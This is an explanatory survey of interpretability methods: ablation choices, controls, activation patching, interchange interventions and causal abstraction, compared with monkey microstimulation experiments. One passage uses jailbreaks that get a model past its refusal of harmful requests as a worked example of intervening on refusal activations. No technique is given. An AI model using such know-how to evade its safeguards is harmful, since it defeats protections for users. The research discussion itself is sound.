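Suppose v = (1, 1), and the model produces h = (3, 1) on one input and (3, 5) on another. The projections onto v are 2v and 4v, so subtracting them leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Later layers can no longer use v to tell the inputs apart, but they can still use the difference perpendicular to v. Subtracting the projections also removes their average, 3v. Adding 3v back gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), so that only the variation along v is removed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, remove directions in this second way.

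The choice of unit can determine whether a mechanism looks specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five language models for the parts that mattered most in each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. They searched once among attention heads and whole MLP layers, and once among single neurons, then ablated the set found for each task. Ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task more than ablating another task's set did, by 0.7 percentage points with the larger units and 29.4 points with neurons.

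However, the important neurons varied from one example to the next. On a typical example, only 3.9% of the important neurons were important in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 88.6% of the important larger units. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them. A claim that a model does or doesn't have specialised parts for a task therefore applies only to units of the size tested.

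### Removing one head and nothing else

Code meant to remove an attention head can easily remove something else. Each head computes a short vector. The model joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, which can spread each head's contribution over every entry of the residual stream.

Suppose two heads output the single numbers 2 and 1. The projection turns these into 2 × (1, 1) and 1 × (1, −1), which sum to (3, 1). Removing the first head should leave (1, −1). Setting the first entry of the final result to zero instead leaves (0, 1), which still contains part of the first head's contribution and has lost part of the second's.

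Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared its results with those of the correct method. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was also near zero, at 0.001. The mistake is hard to notice because the faulty code still changes the model's output and produces a ranking.

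Huang's code therefore checks that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the projection, and that the original output returns afterwards. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) instead checks that removing all the heads gives the same result whatever order they are removed in. This would catch a head that the code skipped, but not the mistake Huang found, because zeroing every entry after the projection also removes every head. Passing the right check supports the claim that the measured effect comes from the head the researcher names.

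### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a component outputs 6 when the right answer is "yes" and 4 when it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. Later layers use this output, a, to compute 2(a − 5), the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The intact model gives the right answer a probability of 88%, for a loss of 0.13.

The table shows how four kinds of ablation affect the loss. Li and Janson proposed the last, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

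| Replacement | Question it answers | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component contributed nothing, not even what it contributes on every input? | 4.87 |
| Mean | What if it kept its average contribution but stopped responding to the input? | 0.57 |
| Resample | What if it responded to some other input? | 1.00 |
| Optimal | How well could the rest of the model do without information from it? | 0.57 |

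All four ablations remove the same information, but zero ablation does more than eight times as much damage as mean ablation. Without the component's information, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, which raises the loss by 0.57. Li and Janson call this part of the damage deletion. They call the rest spoofing, because the replacement value misleads later layers. Resampling makes the model confidently wrong half the time. Zero is far below anything the component normally produces, so the model answers "no" with near certainty on every input. On the dose account, zero ablation exaggerates the signal on "no" inputs and reverses it on "yes" inputs.

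The mean is also the optimal constant here, but the two can differ when later layers respond nonlinearly. To find the optimal constant, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x;\, A = a),\; M(x)\big)$$

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; A = a) is its prediction with component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. If a is the constant that minimizes the average of L, no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Resample ablation, for instance, in effect tries many constants and averages their losses, and the best constant can't be worse than that average.

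Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task, ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. They also tried counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
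|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing and not from lost information.

Optimal ablation uses a constant tuned to one set of prompts, so it can preserve whatever the component does on all of them. A component that signals that the sentence calls for a name does so on every prompt in this task, so neither mean nor optimal ablation would reveal that function. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a tuned constant may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. Counterfactual ablation limits spoofing by keeping most of the sentence the same, but researchers can use it only where they can construct pairs of closely matched sentences, and the replacement may still contain useful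 information about the original sentence.

### Damage from values the model never sees

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes a component's average output, while mean ablation keeps it. Sometimes the model needs that average. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations in LLaMA-2-7B are about 10,000 times larger than the median and nearly the same on every input. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left it at 68.94%, and zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

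These huge activations carry almost no information about the input, but later layers can't work properly without them. Zeroing a set of activations that includes one of them could therefore cause the misleading damage that Hanna and colleagues warned about in the study of language-selective units.

The danger of zeroing activations depends on the model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting the activations to their means instead left perplexity unchanged in both models. The team found no clear way to predict which models would fail after zeroing.

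Even a value that is normal for one component can be abnormal in combination with others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal activity fills a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produced activity outside the normal range in real networks. Such activity is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it switches on a pathway that normal activity never uses.

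The earlier network, with the output h1 + c(h2 − h1) and two components that both copy the input, has such a pathway. If the input is 1 and c is 5, setting h2 to zero changes the output from 1 to −4. If the input is 0 as often as 1, the mean of h2 is 0.5, and setting h2 to that mean instead changes the output to −1.5. These errors occur even though the network has lost no information, since h1 still copies the input. No constant value for h2 gives the right output for both inputs.

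Researchers can't avoid abnormal activity altogether. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value is usually almost predictable from its neighbours, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination the model has never produced. Researchers can more practically check whether later layers react badly to the change. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests, on cases where the truth is known, ways of detecting misleading interventions, but for now the simplest safeguard is to try several replacement values.

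### How much the ranking depends on the replacement

Components with very large effects often rank highest whatever their outputs are replaced with. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small was the most important for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts, though the effect sizes differed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 40.6% under zero ablation of the heads and by 36.3% under mean ablation. Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation.

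The choice of ablation method matters more for components with subtler roles. When Gong and colleagues switched from zero to mean ablation in their search for backup heads, the AUROC of their single-head ranking rose from 0.603 to 0.753, and resample ablation gave a value in between. Their ranking by joint ablation varied less, with an AUROC between 0.941 and 0.974. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that scores for how well a whole circuit explains a behaviour also shift between mean and resample ablation.

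Two ablation methods can give similar results because they make nearly the same change to the network. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1% of units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical contrasts. The effects of zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. For mean ablation, they replaced each unit's value with a single average over all units rather than its own average. In the five models with the highest correlations, this average was almost zero, so the two ablations were practically the same.

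Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation also removed most of the difference between the chosen units and random units. Zero ablation reduced accuracy by 7.61% for the chosen units and 1.68% for random units, while mean ablation reduced it by 7.88% and 5.82%.

Picking whichever replacement gives the clearest result is therefore risky. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the practical forms of mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of heads, and relies on zero ablation instead. Mean ablation may have missed a real difference, or spoofing may have produced part of the difference seen under zero ablation.

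### Choosing a metric

Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.50 and no other answer overtakes it, accuracy doesn't change. But the log-probability falls by ln(0.90/0.50), or about 0.59 nats (natural-log units).

On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 Small ranked the right word first 99.5% of the time, but the average log-probability of that word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Ablating a head could therefore reduce the model's confidence considerably without changing its accuracy, although a sufficiently damaging ablation would lower accuracy too.

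For comparison, Huang also gave the model addition problems, and it got none of them right. Ablation could not reduce accuracy below zero, so finding no change in accuracy would not show whether the ablated component mattered. Log-probability, which averaged −7.44 nats, could still fall. A change in it would be evidence that a head affects the model's predictions, but not that it affects which answer the model gives.

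Log-probability can also mislead, because it falls whenever an ablation makes the model less certain about everything, and a few prompts on which the probability collapses can dominate the average. Subtracting the logit of a particular wrong answer from that of the right answer cancels any change that affects both equally. Accuracy is still worth reporting alongside a continuous measure, because it helps in judging whether an effect is large enough to matter in practice.

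If accuracy is the only practical measure, researchers can choose questions of intermediate difficulty, so that accuracy can either rise or fall. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning, uses 32 maths problems that the intact model solves between 10% and 90% of the time.

### Held-out data and matched components

To avoid mistaking chance for a real effect, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts, then measured the effects of those heads on another 100. The ranking of all the heads was nearly the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce a probability of 44% to 29%.

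Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats. Three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, where damage might disrupt all later layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. These averaged 0.051 nats. No set from either control had as large an effect as the chosen five (p = 0.001).

This supports the claim that the five heads affect copying more than other heads do, including others in the same layers. But Huang chose these five for their large effects, so they were almost certain to beat random heads once the ranking held up on new prompts. Averaging five separate ablations also can't reveal redundancy among the heads. Since the experiment used only zero ablation, part of the 0.412 nats may come from spoofing.

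Random controls are often easy to beat. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did better than all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Random controls are most informative when researchers have chosen components for some reason other than the effect of ablating them. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) gives an example from Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Removing up to 50 of the attention heads that seemed to best capture gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance, but removing random heads did. The test could therefore detect damage, so the problem was how the heads had been ranked.

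A better control resembles the target in everything except the property under study. Whole MLP layers make up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a task's circuit, so an unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of attention heads. Li and Subramani therefore match the control to the circuit by component type as well as number. *Thought Anchors* draws its control heads from the same layers as its targets. This kind of matching becomes difficult when the targets make up much of a layer. If 60% of a layer's heads are targets, a control of equal size has to include some of them.

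Larger ablations also make targets harder to distinguish from controls. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that zeroing a chosen 0.5% of units reduced accuracy by 5.34%, while zeroing a random 0.5% reduced it by 0.97%. When they zeroed 5% of units, the losses were 15.17% for chosen units and 12.72% for random ones.

Removing a component can do more damage than a control ablation even if the component doesn't explain most of the behaviour. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tests directions inside the attention heads of CLIP, a model that links images and text. In all five settings, removing the chosen directions did more damage than removing the same number of random directions from the same heads. But only one setting lost at least half of the accuracy gain that the directions were supposed to explain.

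### Testing whether the effect is specific

Ablating a component can have a greater effect than ablating any random control because the component matters for almost everything the model does. For example, ablating the larger units that Li and Subramani found had a greater effect than ablating matched random sets on most tasks, but the units weren't specific to any one task.

Huang tested specificity by subtracting the five heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, and ablating these heads also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats. For random heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats but varied so much that the result for the chosen five wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056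 nats (p = 0.274), although ablating the chosen heads still had a clearly larger effect on copying than either control. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

For GPT-2 Small, this leaves the claim of a specific role unsupported, but it doesn't show that the heads are equally important for both tasks. Addition is also a poor comparison because the model can't do it, so a fall from one tiny probability to another doesn't show that the heads support an ability the two tasks share. Another task that the model does well would be a better test.

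Using several comparison tasks is also better than using one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a head's selectivity as the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other. If ablating a head does 10 units of damage to the target task and 1, 2 and 9 units to three others, its selectivity is only 1. Subtracting the average damage to the other tasks would give 6 and hide that one of them is damaged almost as much as the target.

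Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder with five rungs: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a role in a mechanism. The evidence from GPT-2 Small reaches the third rung, an intervention effect.

### Ablation followed by retraining

In much of machine learning, an "ablation study" means removing part of a model's design, retraining the model without it and comparing the results. This tests whether the remaining parts can learn to compensate for the missing one, whereas the experiments described so far, which involve no retraining, test what a particular trained model relies on.

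Suppose a model scores 90%, drops to 60% when researchers ablate a layer, and returns to 89% after more training with the layer still missing. Then the original model relied on the layer, but the task doesn't require it. If the score stayed near 60%, the remaining parts would have failed to learn a substitute, at least with that data and training method. Researchers should also give the intact model the same extra training, because that alone might raise its score to 95%, leaving the ablated model 6 points behind.

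Li and Janson point out that retraining generally changes the model, so it doesn't reliably show how the original worked. The retrained model may solve the task differently, or it may rebuild the old mechanism. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model that rebuilt its mechanism for completing a date with a later year than one already mentioned. After the mechanism had been corrupted, retraining on correct examples restored the role of head 9.1, which had dropped out of the circuit. The head could regain its role only because it was still available. If researchers keep a component ablated during retraining, the model has to find another solution, much as an animal does after a permanent lesion.

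Researchers can also prepare a model for ablation during training. Dropout, for example, teaches a model to treat zero as a sign that a component has no information, which should prevent most spoofing. But it also encourages the model to spread the same work over many components. Li and Janson warn that each ablation then has a smaller effect and the model may become harder to interpret.

### Questions to ask about a published ablation

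- Did the researchers check that their code removes the part they name and leaves the others alone?
- Does the main result hold with more than one replacement value?
- Was there room for the score to change, and did they report a continuous measure as well as accuracy?
- Did they choose the components on one set of examples and measure the effect on another?
- Do the controls match the target in number, type, layer and typical activation size?
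- How much did the same ablation harm other tasks that the model does well?
- If removing one component did nothing, did they also remove its likely backups?
- Is the effect large enough to explain the behaviour, or only larger than the control's?
- If they retrained the model, are their conclusions about the retrained model or the original?

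## Can an experiment show what a component computes, and not only that it matters?

Removing a component can show that it matters, but usually not which variable it carries, because many hypotheses predict the same loss. For example, lesions in MT made monkeys worse at judging motion, which is expected if MT neurons carry the direction signal that the monkeys use. But Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) acknowledged in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* that MT might have only a permissive role, supplying a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that holds the direction signal.

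A stronger test is to set the component to a different value and predict the specific output that should result. If MT neurons represent the direction of motion, making the "upward" neurons fire more should make the monkey answer "up" more often. A nonspecific increase in activity would not favor "up" over "down".

### Electrical stimulation of MT

Neighbouring neurons in MT prefer the same direction of motion, so a small electric current can activate a group of neurons with similar preferences. Salzman, Britten and Newsome used a current of 10 microamps, which should directly activate neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. They placed the moving dots in the neurons' receptive field, the part of the visual field to which the neurons respond, and turned the current on during a random half of the trials. The monkeys were rewarded only for reporting the true direction of the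 dots, so they had no incentive to favour the direction the stimulated neurons preferred.

Newsome and colleagues report that stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites. At 29 of those 30, it pushed choices toward the direction the stimulated neurons preferred. In two example experiments, it had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move that way in one and 20.1% in the other. The preferred direction varied from site to site, and so did the eye movement the monkeys used to report it, so a simple effect on eye movements is unlikely to explain the results.

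*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reports that raising the current to 80 microamps eliminated the bias and made the monkeys less accurate overall, probably because the stronger current also activated neurons with other preferences. Moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres also eliminated the bias.

Stimulation can also show that monkeys don't use a signal for a particular task. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which stimulating MT biased coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, even though some MT neurons respond to depth precisely enough to account for monkeys' performance on the fine task. That task required comparing the depths of two neighbouring regions, whereas most MT neurons signal depth relative to the point where the eyes are looking.

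### Momentary and accumulated evidence

*Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, 2006) applied the same method to LIP, where silencing experiments have given conflicting results. Two monkeys judged moving dots and could answer whenever they were ready. At each of 24 sites, the researchers placed one answer target in the stimulated neurons' receptive field and the dots outside it.

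Stimulation made the monkeys choose that target more often, an effect equivalent to adding 2.1% coherent motion for one monkey and 1.0% for the other. They also chose it faster and chose the other target more slowly. Stimulation did not change reaction times on control trials with a single target and no decision to make, so it wasn't simply speeding up eye movements.

These results alone don't distinguish LIP from MT. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) had found that stimulating MT also speeds up choices in the preferred direction and slows down the others. But the drift-diffusion model predicts different effects from adding to the evidence at each moment and adding to the accumulated total. If stimulation adds Δμ to the evidence at each moment, its effect on the total a grows with time t. If it adds a fixed amount c to the total itself, the effect stays constant:

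$$\Delta a(t) = \Delta\mu \cdot t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta a(t) = c$$

The researchers had stimulated both areas in one monkey. In the model that best fitted its behaviour, MT stimulation changed the momentary evidence by the equivalent of 9.3% coherence and barely shifted the total directly. LIP stimulation gave the total a head start of 16.9% of the distance to the bound, with almost no change in momentary evidence. If the total would otherwise start midway between the two bounds and the motion is random, this head start raises the chance of reaching the favoured bound first from 50% to only about 58%. This explains why LIP stimulation affected choices less than MT stimulation did, by an average of 3.5 percentage points compared with 13.1, although their average effects on reaction time were similar.

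This result is more specific than a deficit after silencing, because it places the two areas at different stages of the decision. It is less clear that LIP does the adding. If LIP neurons summed their own input, one might expect the extra activity to build up over the trial as well. A head start would also make sense if LIP represented attention to the target or a plan to look at it. Hanks and colleagues regard these ideas as compatible with their own, since the monkeys were deciding where to look. The comparison with MT also comes from a single monkey.

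### Where the current goes

The main objection to stimulation experiments is that the current affects more than its target. Even a weak current can excite axons that pass near the electrode, and so activate scattered neurons, some of them millimetres away. Signals can also travel backwards along axons into areas that send input to the stimulated one. If such an area also influences the decision by another route, stimulating LIP could change choices even if nothing downstream used LIP's activity. Hanks and colleagues could not rule this out. Spread to the areas that receive LIP's output is less of a problem, because LIP would have to affect other areas to influence a decision.

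Effects can also pass through several connections. In *fMRI Activity in the Macaque Cerebellum Evoked by Intracortical Microstimulation* (Matsui, Koyano and colleagues, 2012), stimulating the part of a monkey's cortex that processes touch raised activity in the cerebellum, which that area reaches only indirectly. Stimulation can also silence an area's output. In *The Effects of Electrical Microstimulation on Cortical Signal Propagation*, stimulating the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays visual signals to V1, raised activity in V1 but lowered it in the visual areas that V1 supplies. After the researchers blocked inhibition in V1, activity rose in those areas too. The study's explanation is that stimulating an area's inputs briefly excites the area and then inhibits it for longer, so an experiment meant to add a signal may also suppress the area's output.

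The MT results hold up fairly well against the objection that stimulation spreads activity to other neurons. In one experiment, Newsome and colleagues stimulated two sites only 250 micrometres apart that preferred opposite directions, and biased the monkey's judgments in opposite directions. When the dots appeared outside the receptive field, the effect of stimulation mostly or entirely disappeared. Indiscriminate spread could not produce these results, though activity might still have spread to other neurons with the same preference. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which variable the activity represents than about exactly which neurons represent it.

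### Activation patching

Activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation from another input, is far more precise than an electric current. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If ablating a component spoils the answer, the component might represent the landmark or the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching in its activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, and patching from an Italian translation does the reverse.

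A well-chosen pair of prompts can distinguish between more detailed hypotheses. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the country of", which should give "Italy", but replaces one component's activation with the one it had on "The Louvre is in the city of".

| If the component carries | The patched model should answer |
|---|---|
| The landmark | France |
| The kind of place requested | Rome |
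| The final answer | Paris |
| None of these | Italy |

Removing the component could make "Italy" less likely in any of the first three cases.

Patching can run in two directions, using a clean run whose prompt produces the behaviour and a corrupted run whose prompt doesn't. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

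The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is either A AND B or A OR B.

| Rule | Clean output | Clean run with A set to 0 (noising) | Corrupted output | Corrupted run with A set to 1 (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a behaviour needs both of two components (AND), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough (OR), noising one has no effect, while denoising either restores the output. A researcher who uses only noising can therefore miss redundant components, such as heads with backups, and one who uses only denoising can miss components that must work together.

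A component can also be "sufficient" in a denoising experiment even though the behavior normally depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects what the head did, but the model still needs the head in normal operation.

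Patching a whole component also can't show how its effect reaches the output. Component A might affect the output only through a later component B, or it might affect the output directly while B also receives A's output and amplifies the effect. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the changed activation reach only one chosen later component.

### Interchange interventions

Patching is most informative when researchers have an explicit algorithm that predicts the result. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S, keeps the third separately, and then adds it to S.

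For inputs 1, 3 and 5, the algorithm computes S = 4 and an output of 9. For 4, 5 and 6, it computes S = 9 and an output of 15. If we repeat the first calculation but replace the 4 with the 9, the output should become 9 + 5 = 14.

The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network, by copying the activation of the component thought to carry S from the second run into the first. This is an interchange intervention. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, and it is not the correct answer for either set of inputs. Other hypotheses predict other numbers:

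| If the component carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The total of all three | 15 |
| Nothing relevant | 9 |

Zeroing the component would be much less informative. For these inputs, it would probably make the answer wrong under every hypothesis except the last. The exact wrong answer would help tell the hypotheses apart only if the researcher knew how the network encodes the sum. Suppose the component stores S + 7 and a later step subtracts the 7. Setting the component to zero gives 0 − 7 + 5 = −2, which looks meaningless. The interchange copies in 9 + 7 = 16, so the output is 16 − 7 + 5 = 14, as predicted.

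But one swap is not enough, because an output of 12 would also fit a component that carries the sum of the second and third numbers. And if the second set of inputs were 2, 2 and 6, S would be 4 in both runs, so even a component carrying nothing would pass. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The Stanford AI Lab post notes that a network can perform a task perfectly and still score below 100%, which means it solves the task in some way other than the algorithm.

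### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on the matching parts of the network. For a variable S matched to a component Z, this requires, for every pair of inputs b and s:

$$N(b;\; Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = H(b;\; S \leftarrow S(s))$$

The left side is the network's output on b after Z takes the value it had on s. The right side is the algorithm's output after the same swap of S. A full causal abstraction needs a match for every variable in the algorithm. The claim always depends on which components researchers match to which variables.

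This gives "the component carries S" a precise, testable meaning. Researchers can test only some of the pairs, and there are too many possible matches to try them all. They narrow the search with probes and similar tools, or train a network from the start to pass the interchange tests for a chosen algorithm.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers can search for a direction that carries a variable by adjusting it until interchange interventions along it succeed. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, they change only the part of the activation that lies along v:

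$$h'_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed even when the component plays no part in the behaviour. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B, and later layers read only the second number. That number is always 0, so the component never affects which answer the model gives. A patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces B's projection onto v, −1/√2, with A's, 1/√2. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). Later layers then read 1 instead of 0, which can push the model toward the answer for A.

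The direction v combines two unrelated numbers. The first distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and the second can change the output but is normally 0. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching the whole component doesn't either, because that only replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0). Both tests are useful checks on any direction found by search.

The problem also occurs in real models. On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role. Patching along directions is therefore still useful, but a successful patch needs support from other evidence.

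Wu and co-workers replied in 2024 that the reported illusions were artefacts of the experiments. The example can also be described in a mathematically equivalent way, in which v is a genuine signal that a second signal along (−1, 1)/√2 always cancels. Makelov and colleagues consider this interpretation unlikely in general, because similar directions should exist in every MLP layer that lies between two components communicating a variable. Under either description, the component has no total effect on normal inputs, so it would be misleading to say that the model relies on it for the behaviour.

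### Mappings that fit too much

Searching for a match can also find one for the wrong algorithm. Suppose the input layer of the adding network holds (1, 3, 5). Patching it from (4, 5, 6) along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3.5, 5.5, 5). The first two numbers now sum to 9 and the output is 14, as if the layer had computed the partial sum. Patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 instead supports a different algorithm, which adds the last two numbers first. Both patches work because later layers add the numbers, even though the input layer has computed neither sum.

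More flexible mappings make this problem worse. Sutter and co-workers showed in 2025 that if the mapping between activations and variables can take any form, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. A sufficiently complex mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself, much as a flexible probe can learn a task that the network never performs, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

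Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings, such as single neurons or linear directions. This makes a successful match more surprising and therefore better evidence, but it assumes that the network represents variables in that simple form. Researchers can test whether a type of mapping is too permissive by repeating the search on an untrained network, or with an algorithm they know to be wrong. If the scores are just as high, the original match is not evidence for the algorithm. Testing on new pairs of inputs also exposes a mapping that has memorised the answers.

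### Unnatural combinations

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers prefer patching to zero or mean ablation because patching copies in a value the component really produces. However, Grant and colleagues' disc example showed that two normal values can form an abnormal combination.

After the interchange, the adding network has a partial sum of 9 and a third number of 5. It would have the same values on inputs 4, 5 and 5, so the patched state may be entirely normal. The concern would be serious if the network had only ever received small third numbers with small partial sums, since the combination might then be new. An output other than 14 would be hard to interpret in that case, because the network might not use the algorithm or might use it only on familiar combinations.

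Where such an input exists, researchers can compare the patched run with an ordinary run on that input. If the later activations differ greatly, the patch has probably disturbed more than the intended variable.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Tracing where a model stores a fact may not reveal the best place to change it. In 2022, Meng and co-workers used a form of denoising to trace factual recall to particular MLP layers, then changed facts by editing weights there. But in 2023, Hase and co-workers found that the tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact.

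The edits explain how this can happen. Each one adds a simple pattern to a weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad W'x = Wx + a\,(b \cdot x)$$

When the layer's input x points along b, the edited layer adds a to its output. If b matches the model's representation of the Colosseum and a promotes "Paris", the edit can override "Rome" without changing the place where the model stores the original fact. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are approximately equivalent to patching along a single direction, so they can also work through a dormant pathway.

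This result undermines the argument that a layer must store a fact if editing that layer changes the model's answer. It doesn't refute tracing, which is meant to find activity that carries the fact in the original model, whereas an edit can work wherever a new signal can reach the output.

### Which claims the evidence supports

All four objections concern the difference between changing an output and identifying the mechanism that normally produces it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should match each claim to its evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, interventions and counterfactuals. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, including cases where a user jailbreaks the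 model by finding a prompt that gets past the refusal.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Researchers can decode refusal from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
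| For one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work on other prompts |

A network without random sampling gives the same output every time it runs the same prompt, so a researcher can rerun the jailbroken prompt with the changed activation and see whether the model refuses. For claims that can be tested this way, Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic in saying that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. It is much harder to establish what would have happened if the model had represented the request as harmful. That requires knowing which activations represent harmfulness, and whether changing them alters anything else.

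They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the methods established. For example, a component might be said to "encode" a concept when the experiment showed only that patching it changes the output. This pilot study gives a rough estimate because the researchers had to decide how strong a claim each verb implies, and they acknowledge that some of these words may just be conventional in the field.

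In their view, a successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to change the behaviour. It doesn't show that the component is necessary or that no other component could do the same, so they endorse testing with both noising and denoising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for a circuit: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples. Even a circuit that passes all four tests may be one of several that can produce the behaviour.

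## What is ablation used for in interpretability research, and how far can the results be trusted?

Interpretability researchers mostly use ablation to check explanations they reached by other means. They remove everything outside a proposed circuit, suppress the features in a traced explanation, or suppress a signal that may be distorting a safety test. Some also build ablation into the training of interpretability tools.

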